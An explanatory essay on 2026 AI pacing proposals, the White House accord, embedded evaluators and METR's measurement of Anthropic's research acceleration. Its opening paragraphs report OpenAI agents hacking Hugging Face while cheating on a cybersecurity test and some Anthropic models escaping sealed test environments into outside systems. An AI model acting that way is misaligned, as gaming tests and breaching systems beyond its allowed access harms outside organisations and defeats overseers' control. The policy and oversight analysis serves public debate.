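On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had changed his mind over the preceding months. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build new models. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

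The agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei said they behaved like a fanatical collective, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. They did little damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same motives could do a great deal. Some of Anthropic's models had also escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems.

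Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. His plan began with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

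The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, lists the possible international agreements in the order of difficulty that Amodei gave them:

| Agreement | What governments would accept |
|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | No use of AI to make biological weapons |
| Testing before release | Checks for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body |
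| Speed limit | A cap on how fast AI may improve itself |
| Full pacing or a pause | A substantially lower overall rate of development |

He argued that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison supports him less than he suggests, because SALT I capped launchers and both superpowers then put many more warheads on them. A limit on self-improvement could similarly lead companies to build stronger models in other ways, such as by buying more chips.

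The Indian Express reports that Amodei did not think American companies should slow down alone while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. He wanted a binding agreement with China before any slowdown went far. He expected legislation to take too long, so he urged companies to start setting standards voluntarily.

### Support and opposition

Altman endorsed pacing within days and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He accepted that monitoring and written safety cases have "significant costs" but thought pacing was worth them. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", though he did not back any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The leaders of competing laboratories had agreed on the principle, which had not happened in 2023, but none had committed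 to a specific pace.

President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagreed, and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A slowdown would need the agreement of both the US and Chinese governments, and each had rejected it partly because of the other.

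Smaller AI companies had a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, would decide how fast the technology could advance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, made a similar point about the later essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his argument that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out newcomers. He added that Amodei, who wrote at length about controlling AI, did not discuss how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

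Both critics have businesses to protect, but the worry about a waiver is sound. Competitors who agree to slow down look much like a cartel, which holds back supply to keep prices high. An agreement written and enforced by public officials would carry less of this risk than one made by the companies themselves. Amodei's later proposals for a federal law meet part of the objection. thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted regulation to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

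Independent experts mostly doubted that a slowdown would happen. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic". She suggested holding companies accountable for the harm they cause and limiting data centres' use of electricity and water. Rivals would not have to agree on these measures, but a country that limited only its own data centres would lose some of its lead.

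Polls suggest that the American public would accept slower progress. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. About as many thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people therefore want both caution and a lead, but the surveys did not measure how many months of that lead they would give up. Support for a slowdown in a poll is also a weak guide to how people would respond if a rival were about to overtake the United States.

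### The White House accord and the channel to China

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
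- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which addresses the summer's incidents. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows the commitments to be made law later.

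The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-regulation, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Senator Mark Warner said the president was not serious about the risks.

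Even so, the administration's position had changed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared a race for "global dominance" and favoured leaving companies alone, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Fourteen months later the president signed an endorsement of outside audits, but he did not give up the race. At the signing he predicted a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

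Trump had hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington the week before (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for the resulting steps towards an incident hotline and further cooperation on AI. A hotline requires less of the two countries than even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, because neither has to give up a use of AI, test a model or slow down. It could still help them prepare for a stricter agreement. Governments that report accidents to each other may learn which kinds worry them both, and they would need a working channel before they could discuss a suspected breach.

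### Inspectors inside the companies

Companies have gone further with embedded evaluators than with any other part of the plan. Six employees of METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, now have office space and company computers at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, says they can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

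Anthropic created three tiers of evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly dispute a redaction, as long as they do not reveal what it covers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

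Some of the evaluators also depend on the companies they inspect. Anthropic directly pays for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that inspectors should have no other significant business with a laboratory they assess. METR is less dependent because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

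To deter the secret head starts in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator might only need to confirm when a training run began or which model the researchers were using. The existing arrangement may be enough for those checks, even if thezvi is right that it falls short of employee-like access. But it depends on the company's consent. The evaluator can report a breach unless the company withdraws access first, and only a government can impose a penalty.

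### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR had begun another investigation before the essay appeared. From 12 August to 29 October it studied Anthropic's unpublished test results, computing and training data, and interviewed staff. On 5 November it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

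The central estimate is based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people who still directed the work.

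In informal polls, employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

The doubling may also be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But METR saw no major shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. The pace could rise again if AI takes over more of the research. thezvi writes in *AI R&D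 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a speed-up this large.

Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern about a roadmap is reasonable for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

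METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This is the best argument so far for embedded evaluators. A government that relied on the company's public account would have underestimated how quickly it needed to act, and an outside group with access to the data noticed the error within three months.

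The finding also implies that short delays would offset only part of the speedup. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 99 weeks. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 87 weeks' worth at the old rate. To return to its earlier yearly progress, the company would have to stop for almost 25 weeks a year.

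### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. WPXI published the Associated Press report as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

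The company is using the time to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic trains its sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also postponed the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

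Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but not most, of the lost time. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and Google, a six-week stop would halve that lead. The United States would lose much less of its own lead, or none, if another American laboratory moved ahead. A delay at one company also gives lawmakers little extra time, because they have to write rules for whichever laboratory is ahead.

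Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait that long before using it to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work immediately. He wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier laboratories and to let a qualified agency extend it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the legal one it proposes.

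The mathematician Olle Häggström considered the offer extremely small. In an earlier post, he had compared the industry to a car going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by 84 days.

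Under the proposed law, by contrast, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, about the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers need. Häggström's figure of six generations is a guess, and he suspects it is too high. But the calculation shows that the length of the wait matters far more once AI can build its successors unaided than it does now.

The next table illustrates this for a case in which research runs at twice its earlier speed, AI provides 80 per cent of the gain, and AI's contribution grew steadily over the past year. Researchers who have to wait can still use older models, so they lose only the most recent growth. The last column shows how many generations would be possible in a year if AI did everything and training took no time.

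| Wait | Loss of research speed now | Most generations per year under full self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 26 |
| 60 days | 7% | 6 |
| 90 days | 10% | 4 |

A legally required wait would impose little burden at first and become stricter as the danger grew, much like a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would also be in force almost continuously. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a 90-day wait would often still be running when the next model was ready.

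The rule has two weak points. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The rule also exempts safety work, which researchers cannot always separate from work that makes models more useful. A better method for making a model follow instructions, for example, does both.

### Stopping alone

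Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and tell the world why. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he concludes otherwise.

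They disagree about how dangerous the next models are and how rivals would respond. In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone removes only about a quarter as much risk as a common rule would. Häggström could answer that a famous company's decision to stop might frighten governments into acting, an effect the model leaves out. thezvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that applied to everyone. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection is about China and how much is about giving up the technology.

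Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for this idea: OpenAI followed Anthropic within days in promising to admit evaluators, and the White House accord soon included outside auditors. A delay is harder to copy, because when one company delays, its rivals gain more by continuing. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. OpenAI could still move quickly towards those limits.

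In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The public saw no slowdown in the products on sale. This does not prove that anyone ignored the call to slow down, since the companies had probably trained most of the models before or shortly after it.

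### What outsiders can check

The second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81 billion. The share price rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that the index provider MSCI added the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the stock. Nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused, but investors evidently did not consider six weeks a serious loss.

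Anthropic gains from a reputation for care and would gain more from a law that held back its competitors. But it also warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals and reduce revenue, and Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The company's self-interest therefore does not show whether it is sincere, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence.

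There is some evidence for the delay itself. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, already stated that the company had postponed the start of a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. But outsiders never saw the original date and cannot see when pretraining begins, and only Anthropic decides whether its security is good enough to start. The 14-day rule is even harder for outsiders to check, because it concerns what researchers do with a model that the public does not have. METR's embedded staff could check both the delay and the rule. METR's acceleration study provides no evidence on either, because it ended before the planned start date.

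The safety gained is even harder to establish, and nobody has measured it. The 18,000 repaired vulnerabilities and the staff moved to safety teams are measures of effort. Anthropic would have made some of the repairs anyway, and the total does not show how much less likely a theft has become. Evaluators could compare the new model's behaviour with its predecessor's, but the six weeks of preparation will be only one of many differences between them. The delay also does not protect anyone from a model that another laboratory trained in the meantime.
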